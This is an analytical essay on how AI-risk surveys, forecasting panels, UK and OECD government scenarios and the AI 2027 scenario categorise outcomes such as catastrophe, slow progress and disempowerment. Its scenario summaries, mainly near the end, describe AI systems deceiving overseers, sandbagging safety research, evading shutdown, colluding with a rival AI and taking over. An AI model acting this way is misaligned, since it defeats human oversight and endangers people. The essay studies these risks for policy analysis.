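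The wording of the questions may be a bigger problem than who replied. The 2023 respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047 and a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation by 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. In another study by the institute, members of the public put the risk of extinction by 2100 at a median of 5% when they answered with a percentage. When they answered with odds, after seeing examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, the median was about 1 in 15 million. Grace and colleagues point out that AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed. Still, the 5% median from AI Impacts is better evidence that many researchers take extinction seriously than of how likely extinction is.

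### Which catastrophe was it?

Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked about causes instead. In 2021 they sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and divided the probability among five scenarios and a catch-all category. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett chose the five scenarios that had been most prominent in earlier discussions. Two come from *What failure looks like*, an essay by Paul Christiano, and one from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

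| Scenario | What happens | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes powerful enough to take over | 16% |
| Influence-seeking systems | Many AI systems with goals of their own gain influence and eventually take control | 16% |
| Easily measured goals | AI systems pursue targets that are easy to measure instead of what people want, and humans gradually lose influence | 18% |
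| War | AI makes a war between humans possible or much worse | 26% for war and misuse together |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe | (included above) |
| Other | Anything else | 25% |

The 26% for war and misuse combined comes from a later analysis of the responses. The original summary reported a mean between 15% and 18% for each of the five scenarios, which would put those two together at 30% or more. The table would then add up to more than 100%, so 26% is easier to believe.

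The respondents disagreed a good deal, so the flat average (an even split over six categories would give each about 17%) doesn't necessarily mean they had no idea. About three quarters of them gave at least one scenario 5% or less, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

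Specialists collectively assigned about half of the probability to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI systems take control, but according to Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, those scenarios took up most of the field's discussion of existential risk. That division of effort could still be sensible if takeover is easier to study or to prevent than war. The gradual loss of influence had the highest mean of the three, by a tiny margin.

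Respondents who described their "other" scenarios mostly wrote about unpublished possibilities. Some described variations on the named takeover scenarios, so part of the 25% belongs under those scenarios. The rest is the survey's most useful result for anyone listing risks, because it suggests that specialists thought a substantial part of the danger lay outside the best-known scenarios. The experiments with car diagrams suggest that even this figure could be too low.

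The survey defined an AI catastrophe very broadly, as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. This includes one in which people survive but use AI so poorly that they fall permanently and drastically short of their potential. One reader noticed that it also includes an odd case of stalled progress, in which nobody builds advanced AI by 2050 and civilisation is then destroyed by a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented. The surveyors had meant to include such cases but agreed that they should have made this clear.

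Another reader objected that putting too much AI and too little AI in one category doesn't help anyone decide what to do, since the first calls for restraint and the second for investment. The surveyors replied that their aim was to learn what might go wrong, not to compare remedies. That is a fair defence of the survey, but a funder could not set its priorities from the table alone.

A funder would also need to know how likely a catastrophe is. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, a 26% share for war and misuse means a 1.3% chance of catastrophe from those causes. If it is 0.4%, the same share means about 0.1%. Combining the 5% from AI Impacts with the 26% from Carlier, Clarke and Schuett would be risky, because the figures come from different groups of experts and rest on different definitions of the outcome.

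One survey design combines cause and severity. For MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 named AI risks over 2025–2030. The results show whether experts think a risk is likely but mild or unlikely but disastrous, which the AI Impacts question about concern could not show. However, the scale has no levels for benefits, and the probabilities for different risks can't simply be added together, because a single event might count under several of them.

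### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

Most of these surveys questioned their respondents only once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveying the same people repeatedly makes it easier to tell a real change of mind from noise. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this since June 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel includes over 300 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

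The Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines three levels of AI progress by what AI can do at the end of 2030. Many of the panel's questions are about what will happen if progress is slow or rapid.

| Ability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
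| Research | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions to hard problems | Fast improvements to existing technology, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would release after normal editing | Prize-winning novels |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with some help | Do these chores in any American home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |

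An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more. It counts even if nobody uses it, because the scenarios describe capability, not adoption.

The panel forecast what share of its own members would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. On average, experts expected 28% to choose slow progress and 23% to choose rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported these shares as the probabilities of the scenarios, but critics pointed out that the two are different. An expert who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose slow progress gives the same answer as one who thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will. The institute has since corrected the wording.

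Critics also objected that even the slowest scenario requires a lot of progress, and that respondents could not choose "none of these". One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" lets people choose the slow scenario for anything slower, and that the question was not meant to capture extremes. This is reasonable, but it means that a complete halt in 2025 and six years of steady improvement could receive the same label. A stall that began in 2029 could count as slow, moderate or rapid, depending on how capable AI was when it stopped.

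### Catastrophe as a count of deaths

In its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the panel estimated the probability of a global catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines this as an event that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. With today's population, that is over 800 million people. The table gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe.

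| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five over the longer periods and by more than twelve in the period to 2030. Experts who explained their answers mostly said that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

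The panel also gave probabilities for a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. An accident that killed 60 people and an epidemic that killed 300 million would both meet this threshold but not the higher one, although no government would plan for them in the same way.

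The Forecasting Research Institute makes such definitions strict so that it can check its forecasts. The panel gave a 50% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count this as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released the models.

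Counting deaths makes a catastrophe easy to recognise but leaves out any loss of power that people survive. The ninth wave includes a question about democracy that partly fills this gap. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, compared with two now. The question would capture rulers taking power from citizens, but not a country that keeps its elections while AI systems make most of the important decisions.

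The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, covered benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 would be 500,000 in the rapid case and 1.65 million in the slow one. Rapid progress would raise annual economic growth in rich countries from about 2% to 5% by 2050, while growth in developing economies would stay near 6%, their average in the 2000s. Forecasters expected life satisfaction to remain almost flat in both cases.

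So the same panel connects rapid progress with longer lives, a wider spread of risks and a one-in-ten chance of mass death this century. A researcher who held all these views could easily fill in the five grades used by AI Impacts, but readers couldn't work out from the grades what the researcher believed.

Another of the panel's questions ranks AI by the size of its impact, whether good or bad. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, 24% that it would be a "technology of the millennium", and 11% that it would rival the rise of humans. Extinction and utopia would both belong in the top category. When asked about the direction of AI's impact, 57.5% of experts expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years,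 and 68.4% expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises a study that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The institute also tried to define an existential catastrophe for this study. The definition covered extinction and an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years.

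One critic estimated that this definition covered only about a quarter of the catastrophes the critic expected from AI taking over. In most of the others, the economy grows quickly and plenty of people stay alive, but AI systems hold the power and humans cannot get it back. A member of the study's team replied that they had wanted a broader definition, closer to the usual idea of existential risk, but had struggled to define an "unrecoverable dystopia" in a way that would settle whether a forecast had come true. Advisers worried about AI had also thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the danger.

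Requiring every outcome to be measurable is understandable for people who score forecasts, but it tends to remove disempowerment from the list, however likely the experts think it is. This is because deaths and economic output have agreed measures, but human influence does not. The study did include a rough question about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the worried participants and 2450 among the sceptics. Part of that gap may come from different readings of the question, since it also counted futures in which people willingly leave decisions to AI advisers.

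## Government scenarios built on the speed of AI progress

Unlike forecasters, governments don't need outcomes they can score, so they can write a set of scenarios without saying how likely each one is. The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises the government on science, has written two such sets about AI in 2030. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published another in February 2026. The two newest of these three sets sort the future by how fast AI improves, so both include slow progress.

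### From 32 combinations to five stories

The UK Government Office for Science developed its first set of scenarios quickly in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted that November. The office published a short version in October in *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023). The full account, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), is dated January 2024 but became public only in April 2025. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed.

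The work began with a list of 27 uncertainties. The office grouped these into five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are both important and hard to foresee:

- capability, or what AI systems can do
- ownership, access and constraints, or who controls the systems and who can use them
- safety, or whether the systems behave reliably and in line with society's values
- level and distribution of use
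- geopolitical context, mainly how far countries cooperate

For each factor, the office described two extreme outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI only responded to requests under human oversight. At the high end, an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most mental tasks, could improve itself and set its own goals. The office calls this split "unrealistically binary", but it made the next step manageable.

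Five factors with two outcomes each give 32 possible worlds. To reduce the number, the office used morphological analysis, which checks outcomes against each other in pairs. There are 40 pairs of outcomes from different factors. If the two outcomes in a pair could not plausibly occur together, the office removed every world containing both. Each pair appears in eight worlds, because the other three factors can vary, so a few such judgments shorten the list quickly.

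This left 13 worlds. Experts then voted, and the office kept five that it considered "sufficiently diverse and interesting". It wrote a full story for each one and scored it from 1 to 5 on every factor. This restored some of the detail lost by using extremes.

| 2023 scenario | What happens by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers release very capable AI agents. Scientific breakthroughs follow, along with accidents and attacks. |
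| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Technology companies sell capable but specialised systems that automate jobs, and the public protests. |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems from many countries compete, and fraud and other misuse overwhelm the authorities. |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A company launches what seems to be AGI. The benefits are large, but nobody can test the system fully. |
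| AI Disappoints | Progress is slower than people expected, investors leave and most of the public is indifferent. |

Voting for a varied set of scenarios makes sense for testing plans, because five similar scenarios would test a plan against only one kind of future. But it means that a future's inclusion or exclusion is not evidence of how likely it is.

The experts thought low capability fit most naturally with open access and weak safety, because slow progress would let open-source developers catch up and a crowd of weaker systems would be hard to regulate. "AI Disappoints" instead combines low capability with restricted access and strong safety, scoring 1 for access and 4 for safety. This is still coherent, since slower progress could give safety researchers more time. But it was the only slow-progress scenario in the 2023 set, so officials who used the set saw slow progress only in a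 fairly safe form.

### What changed in June 2026

The Government Office for Science published the second set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, on 15 June 2026. It kept its method and most of its critical uncertainties but rewrote all the stories. It also made job losses a separate, sixth factor, because a technology can be widely used without replacing many workers.

The office also renamed several factors, to describe them more clearly, it says. "Safety" became "Security", as it had when the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. This factor's contents changed too. In the 2023 report it covered bias in AI systems, while misuse came under the level of use. In the 2026 version it covers alignment, control, interpretability (how well people can understand a system's workings) and malicious use. Bias no longer has its own heading, although the 2023 report had listed reducing it among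 the steps that would help in any future.

Speed also became more important: in 2023 it was part of one of five factors, whereas the new report sorts all its scenarios into three trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) summed up the set as a range from slowing progress to take-off, although two scenarios in the middle have the same speed and differ mainly in what happens to jobs, power and cooperation.

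An annex to the 2026 report matches each new scenario with its closest predecessor. In the table below, each arrow points from the 2023 score to the 2026 score.

| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety or security | Use | Cooperation | Job losses (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 3 |
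| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 | 4 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 5 |

The scores come from the stories themselves. The annex gives "Slow Burn" a 2 for access, but the story has a 3.

The office dropped the name "AI Disappoints" because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Even if models improved slowly, developers could find new ways to build products from them. A capability score of 1 also means something very different in the 2023 and 2026 sets. In "AI Disappoints", from 2023, AI struggles with complex reasoning and usually needs close supervision. In "Slow Burn", from 2026, it writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. The scores are therefore useful for comparing scenarios within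 the same set.

"Open Frontier" combines slow progress with open access and weak security, a combination that the first set lacked and that the experts had suggested in 2023. Its AI systems are no more capable than those in "Slow Burn", yet criminals and hostile states launch frequent cyberattacks, and operators occasionally lose control of systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown. An official who compares the two scenarios can see that slow progress isn't necessarily safe.

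The mix of scenarios has also changed. In 2023, one scenario had the lowest capability score and two had the highest. In 2026, two have the lowest and one has the highest. Someone who gave all five scenarios equal weight would put slow progress at 20% using the 2023 set and 40% using the 2026 set, while the most advanced AI would fall from 40% to 20%. The office does not intend the scenarios to be read as equally likely, and nobody seems to have tested how officials read them, but partition dependence gives some reason to expect officials' estimates to shift in this direction.

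The number of highly advanced futures fell from two to one because the office combined "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" into "Take-Off". According to the annex, it did so because the two overlapped, as both dealt with misalignment. In "Take-Off", the leading AI system has picked up hidden goals during training, deceives its overseers and gains control of critical systems while the United States and China race each other. This scenario is clearer than either of the originals, in which the danger came partly from not knowing what the system would do.

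The merger also left the 2026 set without a story in which the most capable systems are openly available. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", those systems are open source, so anyone can adapt them and no company can recall them. In "Take-Off", the United States government and its leading companies jointly control access. The two futures call for different precautions, because guarding one company's systems would do little about software that thousands of people had already downloaded.

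### What the stories leave out

Neither set of scenarios includes new UK policies. Officials are meant to test whether a policy works in each scenario, which would be harder if the scenario already contained the government's response. The Government Office for Science also left mostly favourable futures out of the 2023 set, because most of the experts it consulted thought good outcomes would require policy. It described a positive future separately, with higher productivity, better public services and faster science, but did not count it among the five scenarios.

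The office acknowledges that a better future is possible and that a UK government which did nothing until 2030 would be implausible. Its five stories include no good future because the exercise was meant to test policies, not because of any evidence about AI. That is reasonable for such an exercise, but it becomes a problem if readers take the stories as the full range of outcomes.

In 2026, the office added "Augmented Growth" to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. In this scenario, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, but people still check and direct it, wages rise and the economy booms. The scenario relies on shared safety standards among allies, including the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK. The most favourable scenario therefore contains something very close to a UK policy, despite the rule against including UK policies. A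 department couldn't easily use it to find out what would happen if the UK stayed out of such an agreement.

The 2026 report from the Government Office for Science excludes likelihoods from its scope. The office argues that scenarios are meant for deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and calculating probabilities would not help. The office's 2023 paper says that numerical forecasts often overestimate or underestimate technological progress and may neglect the role of law, culture and public acceptance.

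These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but a department with a fixed budget must still decide how much to spend preparing for each future. That decision implies some view of how likely each one is. If the office provides no probabilities, each department has to supply its own, perhaps without noticing.

The main stories stop in 2030. Each 2026 story ends with an outlook to 2040, which the office keeps short because outcomes become much more uncertain over that period. The 2030 cutoff affects how much attention the worst outcomes get. In "Take-Off", the possibility that AI poses an existential threat appears in the outlook, as the most extreme case. The 2023 set treated superintelligence as one of ten "wildcards", radical events that the office thought possible but not likely by 2030. Officials could use a wildcard as a shock to test their plans, but none of the five stories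 depended on one.

Existential risk's place at the edge reflects what experts told the office in 2023. Its paper from that year concludes that there wasn't enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from advanced AI, though many experts thought it highly unlikely. For such a threat to arise, AI systems would have to outpace the measures against them, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. All three now happen to some degree in "Take-Off".

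Neither set treats social effects as a separate factor. The 2026 report discusses them under use and job losses, and says it deliberately focuses on technology and politics because this makes for better tests of policy. It suggests that officials who need more detail should work out the effects on loneliness, inequality, education and job quality themselves.

As a result, the scores can hide social changes. "Slow Burn" has the lowest possible score for use, yet in that story many young people depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance, and become less motivated to form relationships with other people. The score correctly reflects how widely AI is part of business and daily life and how much freedom people give it, but someone looking only at the chart would not guess that the story includes a large change in how people live.

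The 2026 set also generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more use. The office notes that capability could be high and use low if access were restricted, or if laws and habits limited use. The 2023 set included such a scenario, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", rated 5 for capability and 2 for use, but no scenario had that combination after the merger.

### Where gradual loss of control appears

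The 2026 report mentions a gradual loss of control only in an annex, under the "Security" factor, next to problems such as AI systems deceiving their operators. According to the annex, people could, in theory, lose full control over AI by handing over more and more decisions, through systems that actively cause harm, or through malfunctions in critical infrastructure.

An idea close to gradual disempowerment also appears in the main text, under other headings. In "Transformation Economy", people keep the final say over major decisions but override AI less and less, and their influence slowly erodes. The outlook to 2040 adds that people will probably become increasingly disempowered as AI takes over more key decisions, even if the systems remain secure. The discussion deals mainly with decisions at work and less with culture or the state.

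The story places this change under job losses and gives security a score of 4 out of 5. That score makes sense in that the AI systems do what their operators want, but the security factor is also partly defined by whether AI will remain controllable, and people in this story give up control voluntarily. A department that used the scores to find scenarios with a control problem would pick "Take-Off" and "Open Frontier" and miss "Transformation Economy".

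The same thing happens within "Take-Off". People nominally approve important decisions but nearly always accept recommendations they struggle to understand, which gives the AI system more room to pursue its hidden goals. Since the story already has a deceptive system, readers may treat this habit as a detail of the takeover, though it would matter even if the system had no hidden goals.

### What the public and officials made of the scenarios

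In 2023 the Government Office for Science and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, hired the research company Thinks to discuss the first set of scenarios with members of the public. Thinks recruited 32 people in three places, and each attended two workshops. The office reports that participants considered safety more important than capability or wide use, and thought government and regulators were responsible for it.

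Participants preferred "AI Disappoints" to the other four stories. It did not frighten them, and one remarked that "society is still here, and jobs are still here". They saw its main risk as money wasted on developing and buying AI. They disagreed about whether it was realistic. Some remembered earlier technologies that had failed to live up to their publicity, while others expected that society would keep pushing for the next big thing.

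This is weak evidence that the public wants AI to stall. The sample was tiny, and participants chose from five scenarios that the office had deliberately made difficult, none of them favourable. When they discussed their priorities more generally, they wanted to avoid AI that was too limited to bring real benefits, and favoured starting with safety and moving slowly towards greater capability, which none of the scenarios described. They may therefore have preferred "AI Disappoints" because it was the least alarming option.

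The full version of "AI Disappoints", a scenario about slow progress, includes a brief financial crisis. The report's summary of the risks that participants identified does not mention this crisis, but participants worked from short summaries of the scenarios and may not have known about it.

The Government Office for Science says that departments have used its first set of scenarios widely and that the set remains in regular demand. Its 2026 report describes one example in detail. The Department of Health and Social Care used the framework to test its health and care strategies, and interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry to check whether the scenarios were credible.

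The department changed the framework by treating highly capable AI as a given. It reasoned that the question for health and care is how the UK uses and governs advanced AI, not whether such AI will exist. It chose "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", and left out both slow-progress scenarios.

This choice is defensible, since AI in June 2026 was already advanced enough to raise most of the department's questions, and three stories are easier to work with than five. But "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" differ from the others in more than capability. In both, social attitudes deter some uses of AI in healthcare, and a fall in the market disrupts AI companies. A hospital that relies on a small supplier would want to know what happens if that supplier goes bankrupt.

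The exercise leaves out slow progress, which amounts to giving it no weight. However, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel took slow progress, as the institute defined it, seriously.

The health department's exercise is good evidence that the department used the scenarios in its planning, but much weaker evidence that they changed a decision, because the report does not describe what the department would otherwise have done. The exercise does show that a category on an official list can still be left out when someone uses the list.

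### The OECD's four speeds

In February 2026 the OECD described four trajectories for AI up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each has variants, and the OECD attached no probabilities to them. The main difference from the UK's approach is that the trajectories describe only what AI can do, not who controls it, how many people use it or whether countries cooperate.

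The OECD's list keeps the speed of AI progress separate from politics. A reader who disagrees with the UK office about China's future role might reject all of "Slow Burn", although its account of AI capabilities could still be right. With the OECD's list, the same reader can accept a trajectory and add their own view of politics. But the list isn't enough to decide which harms to prepare for, because almost any harm could occur at more than one speed.

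The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, uses both kinds of list. It draws on the OECD's trajectories to discuss what AI may be able to do by 2030, and separately sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks arise from widespread use and include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

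Four speeds of progress and three groups of risks give twelve combinations, and the concerns differ among them. If progress stalls, criminals can still learn to use existing models better, so malicious use could keep growing. If progress accelerates, loss of control becomes more pressing because people have less time to test each new system. Effects on jobs could be serious at any speed, since companies may take years to adopt what AI can already do.

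Gradual disempowerment fits best among the systemic risks, but only partly. Citizens could collectively lose influence over their government and economy while still being able to make informed choices about their own lives.

Stalled progress is one of the OECD's four categories, but its particular harms are hard to place in the three groups of risks. A market fall caused by disappointing AI might count as systemic in a broad sense, but the systemic group mainly covers the effects of widely used AI.

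### The harms of stalled progress

The UK's 2023 paper lists four developments that could interrupt progress. Leading companies might be unable to get enough computing power, larger models might stop improving with scale, or good training data might run out. People might also adopt AI more slowly than expected, leaving companies with less revenue to spend on the next model. In its "AI Disappoints" scenario, the Government Office for Science points out that a slowdown could worsen if disappointed investors withdraw the money developers need to overcome it.

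In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 because of limits in computing power, current model designs and data about specialised work. The Government Office for Science lists many harms in this scenario, but only some result from the slowdown.

| Harm in "Slow Burn" | Does the slowdown cause it? |
|---|---|
| AI shares fall in 2028, credit and business investment shrink, and many start-ups collapse | Yes |
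| AI adds very little to economic growth | Largely, though legal and social limits on its use also contribute |
| Companies cut spending on safety research | Yes |
| A sudden breakthrough later catches institutions unprepared | Partly, if people relax during the slowdown |
| China may overtake the United States in AI | Partly, because slower progress favours its strengths in energy and manufacturing |
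| Hostile states use AI agents to influence voters | No |
| Young people become dependent on AI companions | No |
| Displaced workers accept lower wages | No |

The harms in the last three rows come from AI that is already capable enough to cause them, and they would also occur if progress were faster. They belong in the story because a slowdown would not end them. But a fair comparison between stalled progress and other futures should count only the harms that the stall adds.

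The market fall is the clearest of these. In the story, it slows the UK economy for a time without causing a recession, and the market has mostly recovered by 2030. The office, citing a 2024 Goldman Sachs analysis, bases this mild outcome partly on the argument that a crash would probably be less severe than the one in 2008 because AI companies' high valuations rest on real investment, often funded from their own earnings.

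That argument may be weaker now. According to the same annex, outside funding for AI companies grew by 40% in 2024 and by more than 200% in 2025, so outside money now makes up a larger share of what could be lost. A department that tested its plans only against "Slow Burn" would be preparing only for a mild fall. The office recommends also testing plans against unexpected shocks, and a deeper crash would be a good one to include.

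The two UK scenario sets differ on how slow progress would affect safety. In "AI Disappoints", the slower pace gives researchers room to make several breakthroughs, while in "Slow Burn", cuts in investment hold their work back. Both scenarios end with a safety or security score of 4. The effect probably depends on who funds the research. Researchers with public funding could use the extra time, whereas those at a company whose share price has collapsed might lose their jobs. To get the benefit described in "AI Disappoints", a government could protect safety budgets in advance, at modest cost, and would gain something even if progress never slowed.

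The 2023 report deals with misplaced preparation more directly than "Slow Burn" does. Ministers had hoped that AI would help end a long period of weak productivity growth, and if it did not, they would have lost time and would need other measures. The report also warns against the opposite mistake of letting AI skills and infrastructure decline during a slump, because AI might disappoint for several years and then improve rapidly after 2030. Policymakers might also lose interest in regulation just when slower progress had made international agreement easier.

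AI capabilities keep improving in both of the UK's current slow-progress scenarios. The office says that even its lowest capability score describes systems substantially more capable than those of June 2026, and its first key finding is that capabilities will continue to increase. The OECD's first trajectory covers a stall in progress, as does "Plateau", a scenario from the think tank Centre for Future Generations.

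In the OECD's version, capabilities in 2030 are roughly those of late 2025. Progress during 2026 has already ruled that out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that leading models can complete about half the time, based on how long the tasks take people. According to the UK report, that length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months.

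An annex to the same report gives a doubling time of about seven months, based on research from 2025. At that rate, the 4-minute tasks of March 2024 would have grown to about 40 minutes by February 2026. Two end points can exaggerate a trend, and the office acknowledges that success on software tasks doesn't show that AI is equally good at less orderly work. Still, the difference is too large to suggest that progress was levelling off when the OECD published its trajectories. By December 2026, leading models were much more capable than those of a year earlier.

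The low end of the UK's 2023 scale is out of date for the same reason. It described AI that only answered requests under human oversight, but by June 2026 the office was describing systems that already worked with a high degree of autonomy. The "AI Disappoints" scenario could still prove accurate about investors or public opinion, but not about what AI can do.

None of this shows that progress will continue until 2030. A stall could begin in any year, and its effects would depend on when it began. If AI stopped improving in 2029, more companies would depend on it than in late 2025, and investors would probably have more to lose. Criminals would also have better models, and defenders would have longer to catch up with them.

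## AI 2027 and rival accounts of the coming years

The UK and the OECD each wrote several scenarios and declined to say how likely any of them was. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, published a single scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), and called it a best guess. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from the first unreliable AI agents to a decision in October 2027, when the story splits into two endings, "race" and "slowdown".

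Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and resigned partly because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. In a 2021 scenario covering the years to 2026, he correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material in a livelier style.

### The road to October 2027

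The plot depends on a feedback loop in which OpenBrain builds AI that is good at AI research, then uses it to build better AI sooner. AI 2027 tracks the loop with a multiplier, which compares the speed of progress in training methods with what human researchers would manage without AI. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes a week and a half of such progress each week. Better methods account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress about fivefold.

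| Date in the story | What OpenBrain has | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, which helps its researchers write code | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a better coder than any person, running as 200,000 copies | 4 |
| June 2027 | Improved versions of Agent-3; most human staff can no longer contribute | 10 |
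| September 2027 | Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any person | 50 |

The jump in March is small because code was only one of the constraints. Experiments still need computing power, and OpenBrain's staff still have to choose which ones to run. Meanwhile, China has begun to nationalise its AI research, and in February 2027 its spies steal Agent-2.

Agent-3 also stops reasoning in written English and instead passes itself long lists of numbers that people can't read. AI 2027 says that if this doesn't happen, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story should be more optimistic. Training rewards impressive results, but it rewards honesty only where someone can check it. Agent-4 develops a drive to advance AI research and gain influence, and it treats OpenBrain's rules roughly as a chief executive treats tiresome regulations.

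The safety team finds clues but no proof. Agent-4 does better at some safety research when the team adds random noise to its internal computations, as if it had been holding back. Tools that read its internal activity detect thoughts about deception during work that doesn't call for them. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, Congress reacts angrily, and the White House puts officials on a joint committee to oversee the company. The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

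### Six votes to four

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the trust of senior officials by being extremely useful. The economy booms. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control, though few notice. Agent-5 then strikes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and each persuades its country's generals to automate the armed forces by pointing out that the other side is doing so. Once there are enough robots to keep industry running, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon.

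In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and returns to models that reason in English. The government closes rival American projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose researchers work out how to give AI the goals they intend. China's AI turns out to be misaligned and settles for a share of the resources in space. By 2030 poverty is disappearing, and most countries are joining a world government under obvious American control.

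Everything before the vote is the same in both endings, so two committee members changing their minds makes the difference between extinction and prosperity. This is memorable but overstates the vote's importance. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown ending, a delay of four months. The slowdown works because researchers solve alignment in that time, which AI 2027 acknowledges assumes a lot of technical luck. If alignment takes ten years to solve, the cautious vote leads to much the same outcome as the reckless one.

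### What two endings cannot hold

In the hopeful ending, ten to twenty executives and officials control the superintelligence. AI 2027 leaves open whether they give up this power or keep it for good, and treats both as plausible. A permanent dictatorship is therefore one possible result of the slowdown, but a reader who remembers only "race" and "slowdown" will have no separate category for it.

Something like gradual disempowerment happens in both endings of AI 2027. In the race ending, officials come to accept nearly all of Agent-5's recommendations, and the danger comes from the AI's hidden goals. In the slowdown ending, AIs and robots take over most work while many people live on a generous basic income, and the danger comes from the few people who command the AIs. Neither ending shows people losing their influence to AI systems that have no hidden goals and that no small group commands.

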